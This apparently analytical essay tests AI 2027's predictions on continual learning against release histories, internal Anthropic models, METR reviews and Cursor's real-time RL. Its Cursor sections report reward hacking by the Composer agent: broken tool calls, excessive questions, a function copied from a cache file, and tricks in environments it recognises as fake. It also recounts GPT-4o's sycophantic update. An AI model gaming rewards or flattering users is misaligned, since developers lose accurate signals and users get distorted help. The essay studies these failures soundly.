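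Some of the research may also be hard to speed up. An automated coder could write an experiment in minutes, but finding out whether an agent improves over six months with real customers takes six months, unless the company can simulate the customers. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains why simulation is so useful in training. A thousand agents can each attempt the same programming problem on an identical copy of the software, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, though this takes a lot of labour. Superhuman coders would presumably be good at building them, which supports Kokotajlo's view.

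Patel also describes how AI could learn on the job without new weights. People often say that new employees aren't productive for their first six months, so perhaps a model could keep those six months of work in its context window. If context windows become long enough and models use them well enough, developers could keep releasing separate versions with fixed weights. Kokotajlo could then be right about when AI learns on the job even if *AI 2027* was wrong about daily training.

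### Patel rejected the reply, then adopted much of it

Patel became more sceptical in the second half of 2025. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) noted that developers were paying for special exercises to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel argued that the exercises would be pointless if models were about to learn such things at work, and that if they weren't, AI that could do every job was not close.

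Some people told Patel that the exercises were a step towards automated researchers, which would then work out how to make AI learn. He found this "super implausible", because these researchers would lack a child's ability to learn and would have to solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He also doubted that the companies believed it, since an automated researcher wouldn't need training in PowerPoint.

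The point about PowerPoint is weak, since a company can sell a useful office product next year and still hope to automate research a few years later. His comparison with children isn't decisive either, because an agent can speed up research without learning the way a child does.

A commenter under the December essay made this second objection. Someone who thinks learning on the job is 10 to 20 years away at the normal pace could also expect agents to do nearly all the coding within a few years. The remaining 5 to 15 years of work might then take 1 to 3, which again assumes an uplift of about five. The commenter added that a large group of agents could learn even if each one learned poorly. If agents need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but 20,000 copies are collecting it, the group could learn a job 20 times as fast as one person. It couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it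 can't fight 1,000 wars for practice. The group could also learn by training and releasing separate versions, so even this wouldn't require continuous training.

Patel expected some developer to release a feature called continual learning in 2026 and thought it would be real progress, but he wrote that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Counting from December 2025, that is roughly 2031 to 2036, so his earlier date of 2032 falls near the optimistic end. He didn't expect the first company with the feature to gain a lasting lead, because rivals would soon copy it. He also thought that a thousand AI consultants might learn a lot from their work, but that the millionth would probably see little that was new.

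Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that this was a major bottleneck. People at Anthropic were more hopeful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved in 2026.

In November 2026 Patel greatly shortened his timeline for superintelligence, which earlier that year he would have said was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He thought AIs would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Kokotajlo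 had made a very similar argument in a comment on Patel's post 17 months earlier.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel recalled arguing for a year and a half that models were less productive because they lacked certain learning abilities. He had not concluded that they could already learn on the job, and he still thought it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he had come to accept that companies could automate AI research first, which he had found very implausible in December.

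His change of mind is some evidence for Kokotajlo's ordering, because he had publicly argued against it and said he had been watching AI's progress in areas where software can check the answers. But he didn't reach the new view independently. He thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay.

Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026) that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 and put the chance that AIs would surpass any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put that chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. An AI that surpassed every human expert at their own job would need to learn at work or have a very good substitute, so Kokotajlo's forecast still implies that developers will probably solve the problem by the end of 2028.

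## How often did the leading developers replace their models in 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each replaced their main public model roughly every ten weeks between August 2025 and September 2026. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 appears in January 2027 and gets new weights every day. Anthropic also trained models only for its own use, and finished three of them between July and October 2026. Its staff therefore seem to have got new models more often than its customers did, but still weeks apart.

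### Counting the releases

The table starts with GPT-5 and with Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released two days earlier. It covers OpenAI's general-purpose models and Anthropic's Opus models, and leaves out smaller and specialised models.

| Company | Model | Public release | Gap since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 14 weeks |
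| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Early March 2026 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Late April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Late June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 16 weeks |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 10 weeks |
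| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | Opus 5 in late July 2026 | 14 weeks for the two |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 9 weeks |

The release date for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, evaluated the model before release and published a summary on 26 June, according to METR's list of updates. METR published its summary for Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic launched that model, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably released around 26 June.

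The average gap depends on what counts as a replacement. GPT-5.1 was a fairly small update, and without it OpenAI replaced its leading model five times in 392 days. OpenAI also released models just for coding, such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR assessed before its launch, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). These coding models matter for a comparison with *AI 2027* because they are the kind that would do most of a company's AI research.

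| What counts as a replacement | Steps | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general models, without GPT-5.1 | 5 | 392 days | 78 days |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 | 6 | 392 days | 65 days |
| The same, plus GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 | 392 days | 49 days |
| Anthropic's Opus models | 6 | 413 days | 69 days |
| Agent-2 in *AI 2027* | 392 | 392 days | 1 day |

Anthropic's gap between releases would shrink to 34 days or less if the count included its other models, such as Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview. But when a company sells small, medium and large models, updating one doesn't replace the others. A customer who used only Opus would have had a new model about every ten weeks.

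*AI 2027* also predicted, more modestly, that companies would release models more often than every eight months. This was right by a wide margin, since the longest gap in the table is 16 weeks. It was also easy to predict, because Anthropic was already releasing a new leading model every four months when the scenario came out. It had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an upgraded version in October and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the next February.

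Releases sped up. Leaving out GPT-5.1, the two gaps between releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 averaged 105 days, and the next three averaged 61. For Opus, the first two gaps averaged 92 days and the last four averaged 57. OpenAI had planned another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October 2026 but shelved it.

This trend wouldn't lead to daily updates soon, because an average gap of 78 days that halved every year would take more than six years to reach one day. Customers also have to test their own products against each new model, which limits how often developers can release new models publicly. If a developer does move to daily updates, it will probably do so by changing how it trains and uses an in-house agent, and the release dates might not show it.

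### Weights change more often than names

Public release dates do not show how often a company changed its internal weights. Any training run changes the weights thousands of times before it ends. Agent-2 is unusual because OpenBrain starts using the latest weights every day.

We can't tell from release dates how often a company updates the models its employees use. If a company released one model in March and the next in June, its employees could have used the March model until the June one was ready, or they could have received a new checkpoint every week or even every day while customers stayed on the March model.

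Even the weights of a publicly available model can change without a new name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without renaming it, and in April 2025 it trained one of these updates partly on users' ratings. Counting names therefore gives only the minimum number of versions.

Consecutive models may have little training in common, so the count can also mislead in the other direction, by making separate models look like one model improving step by step. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 and Opus 4.7 nine days later. Anthropic said Opus 4.7 was the less capable of the two, so it clearly wasn't Mythos Preview with nine more days of training.

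### Did the new models share a base?

By making several models from one base, a company can sell an improved model without waiting for the next giant pre-training run.

The best-known example is GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes as probably "different continuations of the same base model". A footnote says outsiders generally believe this but nobody has confirmed it. As support, it quotes a claim that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

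Even if true, that claim doesn't quite establish that GPT-5 and GPT-4o share a base model. OpenAI could have pre-trained a new base model on a smaller scale and improved it with a lot of post-training. GPT-5 would then have started from different weights than GPT-4o, even without a successful full-scale run.

Short gaps between releases aren't conclusive evidence of continuous training either. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1, which is too little time to pre-train a large model from scratch. But large companies work on several models at once, and pre-training for GPT-5.2 could have started long before GPT-5.1 came out.

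A shared base would also be weaker evidence for *AI 2027* than it sounds. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could have been related in two ways:

- Base model → GPT-5, and separately base model → GPT-5.1.
- Base model → GPT-5 → GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.1 would have inherited what GPT-5 learned in post-training, including any unwanted behaviors, only in the second case. Agent-2's daily updates are also an example of the second case. The phrase "different continuations of the same base model" fits either case, but probably fits the first better.

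Outsiders have also guessed at how Anthropic's models are related. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier called Capybara, larger than Opus. It also gives an explicitly speculative estimate, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power, that the company used about 10²⁷ operations to train the model. That would be a quarter of what Dean expected for Agent-1.

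If Mythos Preview is larger than Opus, Anthropic probably pre-trained it separately. A larger network has more weights, so a developer can't just load the smaller model's weights into it and continue training. Techniques for enlarging a trained network exist, but nothing in the leak suggests that Anthropic used one.

In its own statements, Anthropic mostly describes what its models can do. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company described an internal Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This description doesn't show which weights Model 1 started from, because two models can perform alike either because they share a base or because the same company trained both with similar data and a similar amount of computing.

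### What employees used before the public did

OpenAI said in February 2026 that its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's own training and manage its launch. The model's weights were therefore still changing during the period when the engineers were using it. This somewhat resembles Agent-2, but the training had a planned end, and OpenAI didn't say how often the engineers received a new version.

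Anthropic similarly gave its employees an early version of Mythos Preview in late February 2026, according to the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Selected outside organisations got the model about six weeks later, on 7 April.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from agents that AI companies use in house. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal model at the time, including its unedited reasoning. So internal deployment was normal by then, and the four companies accepted that it needed some outside scrutiny before the models reached the public.

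People outside these companies had thought the delay was short. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's February grading estimated that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff. He had expected something closer to Agent-1, which he thought a company would use internally for at least four months. He pointed out that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, and guessed that the company didn't yet have Opus 4.6 when it released Opus 4.5. The project agreed that the delay was short and apologised for not mentioning it.

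By the summer, this no longer described Anthropic well. In the August Risk Report, Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and Anthropic intended it for internal use only. Zvi presents Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for staff, though a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic doesn't intend to release Model 2, there is no delay before public release to measure.

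The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and staff survey results, and conducted about 15 interviews. The unreleased models included Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months when Anthropic finished training them.

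| Anthropic model | When staff had it, or when training ended | Public release | Internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Staff had an early version in late February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | About 6 weeks |
| Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 13 weeks |
| Model 3 | Training ended in August–September 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 5 weeks |
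| Model 4 | Training ended in September–October 2026 | None by 5 November | Between about a week and two months |

The leads for Models 2, 3 and 4 are measured from the end of training to the date of METR's report. Staff may have started using a model after its training ended, or may have had early versions before then, as they did with Mythos Preview. Some staff were certainly using the most capable unreleased model by October. In informal polls, they rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR considered very weak evidence.

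The dates also give a rough idea of how often Anthropic produced a new internal model. Model 4 finished training at least one month and at most four months after Model 2, since METR's access ended on 29 October. That is one new model every two weeks to two months, with a middle estimate of five or six weeks. Over the same summer, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about nine weeks after Opus 5. Its internal cycle was probably shorter than its public one, but many times longer than a day.

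This estimate covers only models distinct enough to get their own codenames. Anthropic might have given its staff several checkpoints of Model 3, as OpenAI's engineers used several early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex. However, METR could name a month or two in which each model's training ended, which fits a company that trains separate versions better than one that continuously trains a single agent.

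When Anthropic's unreleased models are graphed alongside its public ones, one can no longer argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its earlier pace. As Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue this from the public models alone. A table of public releases therefore omits some of the models that matter most to a scenario about AI research inside a company.

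Anthropic had kept a model in house as early as 2022, before it had a public chatbot, according to METR's list of the company's unreleased models. By 2026, it seems to have begun making a series of such models in quick succession and using at least some of them in its own research.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on the missing material. According to Zvi, METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version lacks even the detailed description of the data METR saw.

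Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help competitors speed up theirs.

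The public version of the report includes the trend in benchmark scores for internal models, but Anthropic withheld METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the main inputs to its research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Outsiders can therefore see that unreleased models existed and scored well, but they have much less evidence about how Anthropic made each one, including whether its training started from an earlier model's weights.

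新智元 also points out that a better training method improves the company's models only once it is used in the next training run. If Anthropic's researchers found an improvement the day after Model 3's training ended, they might have had to wait for Model 4 to benefit from it, whereas OpenBrain could apply a better reinforcement learning method to Agent-2 that same night. Daily updates wouldn't remove the delay for every improvement, because a new network design or a change to pre-training would still need a new base model.

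Even when a developer replaces its models every few weeks, outside reviews can be out of date by the time they are published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but it came out 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. If the company had been updating an agent daily, the reviewed weights would have been 113 versions out of date.

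### How the scenario's authors graded this prediction

The scenario claimed that frequent updates would make "finishes training" a misnomer by late 2025. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded this claim as on track, using a cutoff of the end of 2025. It cited the base model that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably shared, and added that companies were releasing models more often. It counted most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on track, but put progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

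The point about releases is well supported. From Claude 3 in March 2024 to Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic released a new leading model about every 111 days, compared with every 69 days for the Opus models in the table. The project acknowledged that the shared base is an unconfirmed guess. The project's grade didn't depend on that guess, because a claim that developers keep updating their models would be true even if each update had a different base.

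The reader who commented on the delay between internal and public use would have given this prediction only "a B- to B". He objected that Kokotajlo and colleagues never specified what "frequently" meant. He first took it to mean that a company would retrain its model every day or week on new material from the internet, to keep it up to date with the news, but he allowed that he might have misread it. He also noted that people were still waiting for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to "finish training", so the phrase did not seem out of date.

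The project replied that the passage shouldn't be read as a prediction for 2025, because the scenario places continual learning in early 2027. This is a fair answer to the reader's first impression, since Agent-2's daily updates do belong to January 2027, but it doesn't address his complaint about the missing number. The public record by the end of 2025 showed new models every few weeks or months, which is "frequently" only if the word is read more loosely than he read it.

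The evidence mostly supports the scenario's prediction. Developers updated their models often, in any ordinary sense of the word, and more often than before. But they were already updating them often when the scenario came out, so someone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have predicted this nearly as well.

The remark about "finishes training" has held up less well than the part about frequent updates. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its launch, but in the autumn of 2026, almost a year after the scenario's date for the move to continuous training, Anthropic's most advanced internal models still had training runs that ended, and the company was still replacing one named model with another.

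## Has any developer trained an agent continuously on its own use?

Yes, at least one has, although its agent wrote customers' software rather than doing AI research. Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, trained two models on its users' reactions and sent out new weights several times a day, more often than OpenBrain updates Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. OpenAI also trained a GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

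### A reward for knowing when to suggest nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. The software sends it a request whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reported over 400 million requests a day.

Each accepted or ignored suggestion can serve as a score. Jain gives a simplified example in which Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

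0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training for a higher reward teaches the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training program then changes each weight roughly in proportion to

reward × slope of the log-probability of the suggestion.

Training makes suggestions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. However, the formula is correct only for suggestions from the model being trained, and after an update the old data come from a slightly different model. Cursor therefore has to deploy the new weights to users before it can take the next step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that pace, each step could draw on 25 to 33 million requests.

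Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming people typed as much as before. Fewer bad suggestions help people who find them distracting, but the model seems to have improved more at choosing when to make a suggestion than at programming.

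### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code, so it is much closer to Agent-2 than an autocomplete model is. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how Cursor trains it on real use:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns their responses into rewards.
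2. A training run adjusts all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its automatic tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes out to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release four or five checkpoints a day. Jackson and colleagues write that they can ship "as often as every five hours", which describes the maximum rate rather than the average.

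Training uses real customers because they are hard to imitate. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects, but the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects a fake environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

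Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With real-time RL, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These figures are also self-reported, and it is hard to judge how much they matter without the starting rates. The gains on the two measures of quality are small. They show that the cycle works and can improve an agent a little, but they don't show the rapid growth in ability that Agent-2 goes through.

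### How Composer exploited its rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what its developers wanted.

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid tool calls, so a broken call on a task that Composer would probably fail avoided a negative reward. Training therefore made broken calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

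In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user a question instead of writing any. Asking is often right, but the reward did not penalize asking too much. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Training on simulated tasks has the same problem. For Composer 2.5, a later model, Cursor removed features from real programs and had the agent rebuild them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of rebuilding the feature.

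Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas customers who need working code will complain. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it makes a better model "by definition". But the reward may well not capture that. A programmer finds out fairly soon that the agent hasn't written any code, but people are much worse at noticing when a chatbot flatters them.

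### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with several other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

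A small addition to the rewards can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total and the primary signal makes up the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.69 and the honest one 0.68, so training makes flattery more likely.

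OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

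The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

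The rollback was simple because OpenAI had one earlier version that it knew people had been reasonably happy with. OpenAI started the rollback about four days after it started the release. In that time, a developer using Composer's five-hour cycle could have shipped 19 more checkpoints, each trained on reactions to an already flattering model. The developer could still go back to a saved checkpoint, but it would have to work out when the flattery began, and if it had grown slowly there might be no obvious checkpoint to choose.

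### How these systems compare with Agent-2

| Feature | Cursor Tab | Composer with real-time RL | GPT-4o updates | Agent-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights carried forward | Yes, between checkpoints | Yes, between checkpoints | Apparently not | Yes |
| Time between updates | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours at best | Five major updates in about a year | A day |
| Training data from real use | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
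| No planned end | Not stated | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Newest weights do the company's AI research | No | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

The GPT-4o updates are the weakest match. OpenAI writes that each update involved new post-training, and that post-training starts from a base model. An update would therefore inherit the previous update's post-training only through its data and rewards. OpenAI made separate versions and used feedback from one of them to train the next.

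Composer is the best match, but Cursor has not kept training one Composer model indefinitely. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anything Composer 1.5 learned from real-time RL could therefore carry over to them only through training data or improved rewards. Cursor's account of how it trained Composer 2.5 doesn't mention real-time RL. SpaceX has since bought Anysphere, Cursor's developer, and the next model is being trained from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*.

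So even a company that can update its agent every five hours still starts again when it wants a much better one. A few hours of user feedback can adjust an agent's habits but can't provide the gains of a larger network or a better base model. *AI 2027* partly allows for this by making Agent-2 a new and much larger model than Agent-1, but it attributes most of the later gains to post-training.

Other makers of coding tools learn from use more slowly. Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, trained several versions of its bug-checking agent, SWE-check, and had its own staff try each one, so it could address their complaints in the next. GitHub describes a series of major releases of the Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit, though it calls them "continuous model updates".

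### Teaching a model without damaging it

Researchers have gone further than the companies in letting models direct their own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the list, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If its answers have improved, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar lists.

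The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 200 passages and 974 questions. In one test the model learned a single passage before answering, and in the other it learned all 200 in one training run.

| What the model trained on | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
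| The passage and the model's own list, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own list, after RL (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage barely helped, even though the model could use such passages when they were in its prompt. Training on written-out implications of the passage helped a lot, and teaching the model to write them helped more. But some of that last gain seems to come from the form of the text. When the researchers had the model rewrite each passage in a few different ways, without reinforcement learning, it reached 49.4%, higher than SEAL's 47.0%. Adding reinforcement learning to the rewriting method raised the score to 55.6%.

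SEAL also takes a lot of compute. Scoring one list requires fine-tuning a model and testing it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of 750 such trials took about six hours on two H100s.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a series of passages, updating its weights after each one and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated. The model didn't collapse completely, but it went through only eight updates, and a model updated daily would go through 365 in a year.

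*STABLE* (2025), a later paper, tries to stop this forgetting by adding a gate to SEAL that checks each edit for damage, then accepts it, rejects it or scales it down. Cursor's tests before each release serve a similar purpose. But such checks can only catch problems that developers measure, and OpenAI had no measure of flattery.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Both see the problem, but only the teacher sees a worked example. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers and the teacher is nearly the same model, the weights don't have to move far. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a worked example raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%, so the student could improve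 by matching the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medical cases, one after another, and report that it kept each earlier skill, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost them.

Self-distillation has worked less well on reasoning models. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied it to five models that think at length before answering, giving the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems as extra information. All five got worse at competition mathematics. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the smallest was under one percentage point.

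The likely explanation is that a teacher with the solution doesn't need to stop and reconsider, so training discourages the student from writing words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student then hesitates less, even though it doesn't have the solution. The damage appeared mostly when the models had room for very long reasoning, which a research agent also needs. It was milder when the teacher saw only the final answer.

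Cursor used a related method to train Composer 2.5. Where the agent had made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor gave the teacher a short hint and trained the student on that one step. This is some of the clearest evidence that a continual-learning technique has been used to train a commercial agent, but Cursor used it within an ordinary training run.

### What the largest developers announced

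The optimism about continual learning at Anthropic was about future research, not a product. In January 2026, the publication Transformer still described the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen.

Google's Nested Learning method, published in November 2025, divides a network into fast layers, which change immediately in response to new information, and slow layers, which stay stable to preserve what the network has already learned. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard networks on several benchmarks. Its versions had 0.76 to 1.3 billion weights, while outside estimates put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at around a trillion.

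Transformer quotes two sceptical experts. Ali Behrouz, the method's lead author, doubted it was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still had to prepare the training data, and that Google hadn't tested whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings. I think Liu's objection about data is the more serious one for the 2025 scenarios, because even if a model forgets nothing, someone or something must still decide what it should learn from a day's work.

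### Why long research tasks are harder

Cursor's method depends on quick feedback from a huge number of people. Someone using Composer usually reacts to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring feedback only every few hours or less often, though they think it will be clearer because the user will be judging finished work.

An AI research project could take weeks to produce a result, which is awkward even with daily updates. At Composer's pace, about 100 new checkpoints would come out before a three-week experiment produced its result.

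It is also hard to tell which decisions led to a good or bad result. Cursor notes that a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so the model gets little information about it. Hints can help if the mistake is obvious at the time. For example, a call to a missing tool produces an error message. But if an agent tests the wrong hypothesis on the first day, there may be no error message, and a person reading the record might not spot the mistake either.

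The shortage of examples affects testing as well as training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 31%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about 33,000 results from each of the old and new versions. If one Tab request in ten produced a suggestion, Cursor would have enough results for both versions in under three minutes. A company with 1,000 research agents, each finishing a project every three days, would need about 200 days.

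A large improvement is much easier to detect. With those 1,000 agents, a company could detect a jump from 30% to 40% in about two days. So it could probably recognise big advances quickly, but it would struggle to base decisions on the small gains that one day of training usually brings.

Frequent updates also leave less time for safety tests. Composer's automatic tests fit into its five-hour cycle because they mostly check whether the agent still codes well. OpenAI's review of GPT-4o also included expert testers and a trial with users, which take longer, and it still missed the problem. A developer that released daily updates would have to repeat such a review every day or skip it.

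None of these obstacles rules out Agent-2. OpenBrain could train it mostly on exercises with automatic scoring, and could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Much of AI research consists of short coding tasks, and a company's engineers accept or reject that code as Cursor's customers do. Real-time RL could plausibly work for this part of the job years before it works for choosing which experiments to run. The obstacles are worst for an agent that learns research judgement from its own research, and no agent does this in *AI 2027* until Agent-4.

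### Saved notes and long context

Developers mostly gave their agents saved notes instead of training them continuously. The coding agents in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) also revise their notes after feedback, turning each note into a reusable skill. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts this as continual learning even if the weights never change. By that definition, a company could announce a continual-learning agent, as Dwarkesh Patel expected one to do in 2026, without any new training.

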